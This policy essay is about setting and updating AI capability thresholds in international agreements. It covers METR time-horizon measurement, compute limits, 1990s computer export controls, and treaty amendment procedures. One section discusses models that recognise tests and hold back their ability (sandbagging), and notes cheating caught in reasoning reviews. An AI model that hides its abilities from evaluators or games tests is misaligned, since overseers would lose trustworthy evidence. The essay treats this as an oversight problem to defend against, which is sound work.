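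The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower time horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is thus much more reliable than any single reading, which is a problem for a treaty because a limit applies to a single reading.

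A limit written as "ten times the current time horizon" would also be stricter or looser depending on where it started. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

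### Why measurement is getting harder

Timing people on longer tasks costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, next year's set would need 32,000 hours, or about sixteen years of one person's full-time work. METR could estimate the human times instead, but such estimates are less accurate than a single timed attempt. METR found that 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length.

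Measurement is also difficult because much of AI research has no answer that a computer can check. One example is choosing a research direction, which the draft definition of "AI research" in the example clause includes. METR had models design new AI tests, which its staff then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff did not consider any of the tests useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These are the opinions of a small group, so another group might place the bar elsewhere. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

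This leaves the technical body with precise measurements of the part of AI research that models are best at and rough measurements of the rest. It should report the two separately, because a single score would hide a sudden improvement in judgement, which may well be the last thing a model needs before it can do research without people.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that a model tries its best. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or show less ability than it has.

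This weakens a negative result much more than a positive one. Suppose that, before testing, the body thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is over a limit. If the test never misses, a negative result brings this down to zero. But if a model over the limit would hold back half the time, the chance that it is over the limit despite a negative result is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 18%

The 50% is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for any current model. A positive result still counts if the testers have ruled out cheating, because a model can't demonstrate an ability it lacks.

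One partial remedy is to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to do this when METR tested GPT-5 before its release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also caught many cases of cheating. This works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and METR expected to need considerable further work as models improved. Records of ordinary use are another check, since a model that does well at a company's real work but badly on similar tests deserves a closer look. Even with these checks, the body should report a negative result as a failure to find the ability, along with its estimate of how often the test would miss it.

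### Access and confidentiality

The example clause restricts developing AI, so testing public models is not enough. The body would need several kinds of access:

- It needs the most capable model that the developer has, including versions still in training, because a company could use a model for research for months before it releases anything.
- It needs a version that does not refuse dangerous tasks, and the same tools and computing budget that the developer's own researchers get. Otherwise a low score may only reflect a weak set-up.
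- It needs the model's written reasoning and answers to questions about its training. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading.
- It needs records of the developer's real research tasks, from which to choose its sample.

Companies have good reasons to worry about sharing the evidence needed to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's main finding that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling, which falls well inside that range. Readers can do little to narrow the range because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at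 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a legitimate aim, and METR had negotiated a useful protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. But the arrangement was voluntary, and a company that disliked the terms could have refused the assessment.

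The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a more durable model, because its inspectors regularly visit factories whose owners have trade secrets. Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, may ask only for the information it needs. Governments mark what they consider confidential, and only staff who need the information for their work may see it. Those staff sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. A government can take steps to protect sensitive equipment during an inspection, but it must still show it is complying. If information leaks, the head of the OPCW must investigate, and a special commission can settle disputes between a government and the organisation.

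Inspectors can protect a factory's secrets by setting their chemical analyser to compare a sample only with a library of relevant chemicals. The analyser then displays either a match or nothing, so it does not reveal what else the factory makes.

An AI body could work in much the same way. Its staff would test the model on the company's premises or over a controlled connection, without copying it. The parties would receive the time horizon and its error range, but no description of how the company trained the model. The company could limit what the public reads, but it could not stop the body from using evidence or from reporting whether the model had met an indicator. The body's tests must also stay secret, so the company should not keep records of them. METR keeps most of its tasks private because a developer that saw them could train on them.

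The comparison is limited because exploiting a chemical process takes a factory, whereas an inspector who learns a valuable training method cannot forget it and could explain it to a competitor in a few sentences. The body should therefore learn as little as possible about methods. It can measure a time horizon without knowing them, but investigating why progress has sped up, as METR did at Anthropic, probably requires that knowledge.

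### The measurement step of the example clause

A time horizon could serve as the fixed test that supplements the sample of real tasks in the example clause. The parties might, for instance, set the limit at 40 hours, a working week, at a 50% success rate. A limit that high could still give early warning, because models do much worse on real work than on the tests. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of real two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a time horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. If that ratio held, 40 hours on the tests would correspond to roughly four hours of real work. The ratio is very rough, and Naam argues that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

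Now take a model that scores 27 hours, and assume an error of a factor of two either way, as on METR's older tasks. The plausible range is 13.5 to 54 hours. Whether the model has crossed the limit depends on which of these numbers the rule counts:

| The rule counts | The rule applies once the central estimate reaches | Timing, at a doubling every 3.6 months | Model with a central estimate of 27 hours |
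|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound | 20 hours | 3.6 months before a central-estimate rule | Over the limit |
| The central estimate | 40 hours | – | Under |
| The lower bound | 80 hours | 3.6 months after a central-estimate rule | Under |

The parties could spend a year negotiating the 40-hour limit and still disagree by more than seven months about when it applies. A factor-of-two error in the measurement shifts that date by one doubling time.

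The choice between these rules again depends on how the parties weigh a missed danger against a false alarm. If the range covers 95% of the probability and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the model's true time horizon is above 40 hours. If a time horizon above 40 hours is treated as the danger itself, a party should want to act if it considers a miss more than about six and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Under the upper-bound rule, the parties act at a probability of 2.5%, which makes sense if they consider a miss at least 39 times as bad. The central-estimate rule makes sense if they consider the two mistakes equally bad.

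If crossing the limit leads only to a quick review, a false alarm does little harm, so the upper bound is the better choice. A mistaken halt does far more harm, so the parties might reasonably require the central estimate to be over the limit, or a second kind of evidence, before they impose a halt.

An upper-bound rule also gives a developer a reason to want a precise result, whereas under a lower-bound rule it benefits from a vague one and has a reason to offer poor access. If better access and more tasks cut the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4, the upper bound for the 27-hour model would fall from 54 hours to about 38, just under the limit. A developer under the upper-bound rule might complain that it was being penalized for the weakness of the body's tests, so the body should let it fund additional tasks, as long as the body chooses them.

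More tasks would not correct a systematic error in the human times. The drafter can keep that error out of disputes by making the task lengths part of the definition:

> A model meets the time-horizon indicator when the upper end of the 95% range for its 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. The body measures this on unpublished tasks, using task lengths it fixed before the test. The model has the tools and budget that the developer's researchers use, and makes at least six attempts at each task. An attempt that succeeds by cheating counts as a failure.

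A "40-hour task" then means one that the body has listed as 40 hours, even if a typical researcher would need 60. A developer could no longer escape the limit by timing slower or faster people, and the body could still compare models fairly because the same lengths would apply to all of them. If the body later found that its lengths were wrong, it would have to correct them openly for every model, and the parties would have to decide whether to keep the limit at 40 hours.

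## Keeping compute thresholds in step with technology

A time-horizon test needs a trained model, and by then the developer has spent most of the money. Training compute is a cruder measure, but a regulator can know it before the model exists. For most language models it is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A much more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

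A regulator can also estimate compute from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without knowing the model's design. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, so a declared 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is not clearly below a limit of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues think that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the main training run that a model will exceed a limit. Because compute costs money, most small firms and universities stay below a high limit.

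Training compute works as a proxy for overall capability because models trained with more of it get better at predicting text, in a very regular way, and their average scores across many tests also rise. It is a poor guide to any single ability, since two models with the same training compute can differ a lot in their cyberattack or biology skills.

### How the proxy decays

The link between compute and ability has weakened because developers have better algorithms, use better data, and do more training after the first stage, which uses the most compute. This later training can add particular skills with comparatively little compute, and a developer can apply it to an old model repeatedly.

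A count of training compute leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models do each time someone uses them. It can also miss the effect of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the large model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and the small one took 2 × 10²⁴. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, but it is well under a limit of 10²⁵ unless the rule also counts some of the large model's training compute.

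The EU's AI Act counts "cumulative" compute, and Erben and colleagues suggest including all compute that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that any such definition gives developers a reason to design around it. They also admit they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, before reasoning models spread.

### Limits on computer exports

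The United States has faced a similar problem before. In the 1990s it required a licence to export powerful computers to countries such as China, India and Russia, which might use them to design weapons. The limit applied to a computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas an AI limit applies to the total number of operations in a training run.

| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia | Main basis |
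|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | A Stanford University study of whether the computers could be controlled |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | A forecast that 26,000 MTOPS machines would be common by early 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | A forecast that 32-processor machines would be common by early 2002 |
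| April 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new unit | A government review, then agreement among 40 states |

The president made the changes up to 2002, with advice from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy and the National Security Council. Under a defence law for the 1998 fiscal year, he had to justify each change to Congress. His report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, every military use the computers might have, and how those uses would affect American security.

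*Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 limits lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them.

Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) described a limit that ordinary hardware could already exceed. Officials had set it at 28,000 MTOPS, slightly above the fastest machine they expected to be widely available within months. But engineers could link cheap computers, each legal to export without a licence, into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and an Indian research centre had built a cluster of this kind. The limit therefore did little to stop a buyer who could assemble a cluster.

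The president's report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses for computers at or below the new limit. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers with speeds between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. Improvements in office computers did not make these uses less dangerous. Officials were reasonably tracking what they could still control, but the law also required them to assess what the computers could do in the wrong hands.

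In 2002 officials made the opposite mistake. The computer industry had asked for a higher limit and told them that 32-processor machines would soon be widely available. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one was making such a machine and some of the others had no plans to (*Export Controls*, 2002). The government had not done its own study of foreign availability. Commerce officials said this was because industry had made its case informally.

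The departments also disagreed about clusters. State argued that clusters made the fast machines impossible to control, while a Defense analysis had found that a cluster was no real substitute for a single fast machine. The right limit largely depended on this technical question, but nobody was responsible for settling it. In 2000 GAO had recommended that an expert panel review the whole system. Commerce and Defense replied that they were already studying the matter, but produced no documents when GAO asked for them.

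The United States also raised its limit in January 2002 without the consent of the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that coordinates such controls. The group raised its own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that December, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The American limit rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

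### When the unit itself fails

By then the unit, MTOPS, was also a problem. Officials, companies and academics at a December 1997 meeting had found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. In 2000, government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was outdated and invalid. A replacement metric took effect in 2006, after the Departments of Defense and Energy tested what their programmes needed.

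The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains the new measure, adjusted peak performance. It takes a machine's top speed at high-precision arithmetic and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised type that suited military work, or by 0.3 for others. With the limit at 0.75, a vector machine needed a licence above about

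0.75 / 0.9 = 0.83

trillion operations per second, and an ordinary cluster only above

0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5

trillion. The government could therefore keep controlling specialised machines while giving up on clusters that China could already build.

The new formula ignored low-precision arithmetic because cheap chips could do a lot of it, which inflated their ratings by up to a factor of two. This made sense in 2006, but developers now train AI models largely with low-precision arithmetic. A body that used the formula for AI would therefore leave out most of the computation it needed to measure. A technical body needs the authority to propose a new unit of measurement as well as a new threshold.

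Officials also lost track of some limits. One licensing procedure still used 500 MTOPS in 2006 because officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it in earlier revisions. The limit for anti-terrorism controls was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. The government kept that limit and converted it to 0.00001 in the new unit.

### Current limits on AI

The EU presumes that a model above its limit of 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the limit. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose the number to cover the leading models of late 2023.

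California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. The California law counts compute from later training as well as the first stage. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

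Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits in their draft treaty, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². They chose a cautious figure for the ban partly because many models close to the frontier in 2025 were only slightly above it. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The lower limit would let inspectors monitor runs as small as a hundredth of the size at which the ban begins.

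The draft also bans clusters of more than 16 advanced chips (Nvidia H100s or their equivalent) outside monitored sites. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so they would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. The chip rule therefore supports the ban at 10²⁴ fairly well, though a small hidden cluster could still break the monitoring rule at 10²².

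Other proposed treaties set limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, according to Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. This ten-thousandfold range suggests that the drafters disagree about the purpose of a limit as well as the evidence. Most agree that the limit will need frequent revision. One proposal would have the parties meet each year to review it, while Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest a review every couple of months.

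The EU has found even one revision difficult. France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and Erben and colleagues recommended a limit of 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year. In February 2026 the Commission included a review of the limit among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). In April it still had not committed to an update, although it can make one by itself and tens of models were about to pass the existing limit (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

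### Should the limit go down or up?

Suppose that the parties want a limit to keep catching models of the same ability. If developers need r times less compute each year for the same result, a limit that starts at C should after t years be

C / r^t

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That makes r about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. For a limit that starts at 10²⁵:

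| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.8 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5.3 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²² |

EU legislators agreed on their limit in December 2023, so the last column applies now. On the central estimate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model from late 2023 with less than half the compute that Scher and colleagues would ban. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of 25 after only three years. All the estimates may also be too low, because they are based on models trained up to 2023 and leave out most of the gains from later training and from extra computation during use. Better estimates are hard to get because testing a new method at full scale means paying for additional, very large training runs.

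If the draft treaty's restrictions on research kept r at 1.1, a limit of 10²⁴ would need to fall by a factor of only 2.6 in ten years.

Growth in training compute creates pressure in the other direction. Compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year, including many no longer near the frontier. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their error ranges together span 25 to 2,007 models.

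Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August. If a thorough evaluation took four people two months (an invented figure), the unit could do 54 a year by doing nothing else.

To keep catching only the leading models, the limit would have to rise with their compute. With compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a limit of 10²⁵ would have to reach about 9 × 10²⁶ after three years, about 2,000 times the 4.6 × 10²³ needed to hold ability constant. Two competent experts told to "keep the limit up to date" could therefore recommend numbers 2,000 times apart.

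So the parties have to tell the body what the limit is for. The EU's definition compares models with "the most advanced" ones, which supports a higher limit. An agreement that aims to keep everyone below a dangerous level of ability needs a lower limit, unless society has become better at coping with that ability. Erben and colleagues recommend the first approach, using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest other legal tools for older abilities that become cheap to reproduce. This is sensible for a small regulator but would poorly suit a treaty whose parties fear that a particular ability will spread.

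### Alternatives to a fixed limit

The parties could write a formula into the agreement that changes the limit without a vote. Developers could then plan ahead, and no party could keep a loose limit in place by refusing to agree to a tighter one. But a formula that lowers the limit depends on an estimate of r, and after three years an error in that estimate can put the limit far from where it should be. New training methods also tend to arrive suddenly. A formula is probably safe for six months or a year at a time, with the body free to correct r at each review.

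Another option is to set the limit relative to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of it. This needs no estimate of r, but it gives the leading company some control over everyone's obligations. If the largest run is 10²⁷, the limit is 10²⁶. If a company then discloses a run of 10²⁸, the limit rises to 10²⁷, and a rival's model at 5 × 10²⁶ is no longer covered even though it hasn't changed. Averaging over several leading models would reduce this problem.

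Experts made similar suggestions for computer exports in 2000. One was to require licences for any machine fast enough to be among the world's 500 most powerful, using a public list that academics updated twice a year. Another was to tie the limit to sales of ordinary processors. A government official called this approach flawed because it had no connection to national security. The same objection applies to any limit that only follows the market.

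A limit could also apply to a company's total AI spending instead of to individual models. It would cover everything a large developer does, including later training, internal models and heavy computation during use, and the developer could not escape it by splitting one model into several. SB 53 similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a spending limit could miss a small company that distils a large model, since it might spend very little, and a revenue limit would miss a government laboratory, which has no revenue. A spending limit would also go out of date, because the same money buys more capability as computation gets cheaper and algorithms improve.

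Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposes counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This could help with harms that come from wide use, but it would miss a powerful model that a company keeps for its own researchers.

The most promising alternative is to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to test, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Experts in the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. If the final decision is based on test results, an error in the compute limit wastes some effort or leaves some models untested, but does not by itself ban any model.

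The body could also set two compute thresholds that move in opposite directions. The lower one would fall as algorithms improve, and a developer that passed it would have to notify the body and run a short standard test. The higher one would rise as the leading models use more compute, and passing it would trigger a full evaluation. A model between the two would get the full evaluation only if it did unusually well on the short test.

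If 200 models a year exceeded the low limit and each short test took one person two days, the testing would take 400 days of work a year, or about two full-time staff, which even a unit of 36 could spare. This screening would still miss some dangerous models, because a model may hide its ability on a short test and a distilled model may fall below both limits. The body would therefore need the power to call in any model for evaluation, as the Commission can.

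Test results can also help the body check the compute figures. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. If a model declared at 10²⁴ operations scores as well as models trained with 10²⁶, the developer may have under-reported its compute. It may instead have distilled a larger model or found a much better way to train, in which case the body's estimate of r is out of date and the low limit needs to come down.

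## Procedures for changing a threshold

When the body finds that a limit needs to be lowered, someone still has to make the new limit binding. An ordinary treaty amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Negotiators therefore often agree in advance on a quicker procedure for changing the technical parts of a treaty. These procedures differ mainly in who can block a change and whether it takes effect if nobody acts.

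### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers without anyone ratifying the change. UNEP's *Article 2* sets out the procedure in its ninth paragraph:

1. The parties assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the expert panels' reports.
2. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
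3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, they may vote, and the adjustment needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
4. The UN notifies every party of the decision. Six months later it binds all of them, unless the decision sets a different date.

A proposal to adjust the Montreal Protocol normally needs at least a year, and the notification adds some time. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992, and according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* these took effect on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

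The parties have never used the voting rule. When they struggled to fill a committee in 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that a vote would be the first in the treaty's history. The rule may still discourage a lone objector, since the others could outvote it. It also protects each group of countries from the other. In a hypothetical vote of 140 developing and 45 developed countries, two-thirds would be 124 votes, but 23 developed countries, an eighth of the total, could block the change. An earlier wording, which UNEP also publishes, favored heavy users of the chemicals because the two-thirds had to account for at least half of total consumption.

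Adding a new chemical takes an amendment. The parties sometimes adopt adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting. A United Nations notice from 1997, for example, announced adjustments that would take effect in six months alongside an amendment that needed ratification. The newest amendment, which covers the refrigerants called HFCs, dates from October 2016 and took effect in January 2019. Twenty-five of the treaty's 198 parties had still not ratified it by July 2026.

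Drafters of AI commitments should therefore define "adjustment" broadly. Lowering a limit from 40 hours to 30 would clearly count. Replacing a unit of measurement, as the American export rules had to do in 2006, should count too, or the body may have to wait years to replace a unit that no longer works. The Montreal Protocol is a modest precedent, since its parties can also adjust the ratings for how much each chemical damages the ozone layer or warms the climate.

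### The Novichok change

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an ordinary amendment fails if any state votes against it, and otherwise every state that voted for it must ratify it. The lists of chemicals have a simpler procedure, which the parties first used after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed. The treaty's general ban covered it, but none of the lists did, so no state had to declare it. Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that those governments kept the agents out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and to avoid publicising a new class of weapon.

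The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Most of the dates below come from *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study by a former OPCW official.

| Step | Time the treaty allows | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A state sends in a proposal | – | 16 October 2018 |
| The OPCW's director-general evaluates it | 60 days | 14 December 2018, after 59 days |
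| The Executive Council makes a recommendation | 90 days from the proposal | 14 January 2019, after 90 days |
| Any state may object | 90 days from the recommendation | Russia objected on 9 April |
| If anyone objects, the annual conference decides | Next session | 27 November 2019 |
| The change takes effect | 180 days after notification | 7 June 2020 |

The whole process took 600 days. Without Russia's objection, the change could have taken effect in October 2019, eight months earlier.

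Russia made a rival proposal covering five groups of chemicals. The council rejected it, largely because OPCW staff had found that the fifth group did not meet the criteria for the list, and Burundi objected to the rejection. Both proposals therefore went to the conference. Russia dropped the fifth group, and the three sponsors stopped short of merging the texts. The parties adopted both by consensus on the same day, as OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) records. The list gained one more Novichok and two families of a different nerve agent that the United States had once studied. The delay therefore produced a somewhat better list, and Russia did not reject the result.

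A long wait also gives states time to get around a rule before it takes effect. The treaty does not require states to declare dismantled sites that had worked with the new chemicals. A month after the Skripal attack, Russia announced the demolition of the institute where Novichoks were reportedly developed. An AI developer with six months' warning could also rush through training runs that the new limit would forbid.

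In August 2020, two months after OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any list. Kelle concludes that lists will always have such gaps and suggests that the parties reaffirm the general ban.

### Tacit acceptance in shipping treaties

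The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, stopped letting governments block a change through inaction. Under its 1960 treaty on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only once two-thirds of the parties had accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances. The replacement treaty of 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Amendments now generally take effect in 18 to 24 months.

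South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (acts.co.za, 1951) includes the text of the 1974 treaty. Any government can propose a change to the technical rules, which the IMO circulates for six months. Two-thirds of the governments voting in its safety committee must then adopt the change. Governments then have at least a year to object, and the change fails if more than a third of them do, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later, except for governments that objected. Any other government can delay applying it for up to a year.

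The exemption would be a serious weakness in an AI agreement. The country most likely to object to a tighter limit is one with a model just above it, and its rivals would have little reason to comply while it was exempt. The shipping treaty offers a partial remedy, because other countries need not recognise an exempt country's safety certificates on the matter in dispute. Parties to an AI agreement could refuse to let an exempt country's models into their markets, though this would not affect a model that a company uses only for its own research. The tonnage rule would also need care, because if drafters replaced tonnage with AI chips, a country that owned half the world's supply could block any change alone.

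Tacit acceptance can help a change only after governments have adopted it. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft system of fuel standards and charges for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. When they met to adopt it that October, the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance instead, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, points out in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that this would have made the start date uncertain, and that some deadlines in the text might have passed before the rules took effect. Members never voted on this proposal. They voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*.

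The talks ended on 4 December 2026, again without adoption. Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, reports that members agreed on an outline for a new text, with rules taking effect in 2029, two years later than planned. The new text is weaker in several respects. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes one of them, an option for shipowners to invest in green projects, and perhaps profit from them, instead of paying into a common fund. The IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, argued that forcing a vote could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and checks that the rules would need. He may be right, since governments that lost the vote would still have had to enforce the result.

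Some members had doubted that a treaty on pollution from ships was the right place to create a large fund. A quick procedure works best for changes that everyone recognises as technical, and using it for a new political bargain can lead parties to dispute the procedure itself. The 2025 adjournment also delayed a pollution control area in the North-East Atlantic that few members opposed, because it was in the same package. An AI body should send each change to the parties separately.

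### Delegated acts in the European Union

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations by delegated act, which is a rule the Commission adopts under a power that legislators gave it in an earlier law (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission can also use delegated acts to add benchmarks and indicators. Article 97 gives the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

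This is the quickest of the four procedures, but it hasn't changed the threshold so far. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update in September 2025. The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art" (DATUREX, 2024), but the law sets no date and lets the Commission decide when a change is necessary. A fixed date by which the Commission had to publish a decision would probably have done more to keep the threshold current than an even shorter period for objections.

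| Procedure | Who proposes | Who can stop it | Shortest usual time | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | The parties, based on expert assessments | Any party while decisions are by consensus; in a vote, just over a third of voters, or half of either group of countries | 12 months from proposal | Limits and harm ratings for chemicals already covered |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, simplified change | Any party | One party can send it to the annual conference | 9 months, plus time to evaluate the proposal | Lists of chemicals, and administrative or technical parts of other annexes |
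| Tacit acceptance, 1974 safety treaty | Any party | Just over a third of voters at adoption; afterwards, just over a third of parties or half of world tonnage | 24 months from proposal | Most technical rules |
| EU delegated act | The Commission | The Parliament or the Council | About 3 months from adoption | The AI Act's compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators |

### How far AI moves while the parties wait

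METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, after m months they will have grown by a factor of

2^(m / 3.6)

The last column below applies this to the 40-hour limit in the example clause. It gives the time horizon of the best models on the day the body would have to start for the limit to be in force when those models reach 40 hours.

| Time | What takes this long | Growth | Best models when the body must start |
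|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | The emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, before it lapses | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 6 months | The wait after notification of a Montreal adjustment | 3 times | 13 hours |
| 12 months | A Montreal adjustment from proposal to force | 10 times | 4 hours |
| 600 days | The Novichok change | 45 times | 54 minutes |
| 4 years | The longest gap between Montreal assessments | 10,000 times | 14 seconds |

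The four-year figure is the extreme case, since the parties to the Montreal Protocol can ask their experts for a report in any year. Growth could also slow, and a limit that worked would itself slow it. With a doubling time of seven months, growth over a year would be about threefold instead of tenfold. Other quantities change more slowly. On Epoch AI's central estimate, the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, so a compute limit would weaken much less during a year's wait.

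The limit does not have to change just because models improve quickly. If a 40-hour model is dangerous, it is just as dangerous when the best models reach 400 hours. The parties need a quick procedure for changing the limit when they learn that they chose the wrong number or that the test no longer measures the ability they care about.

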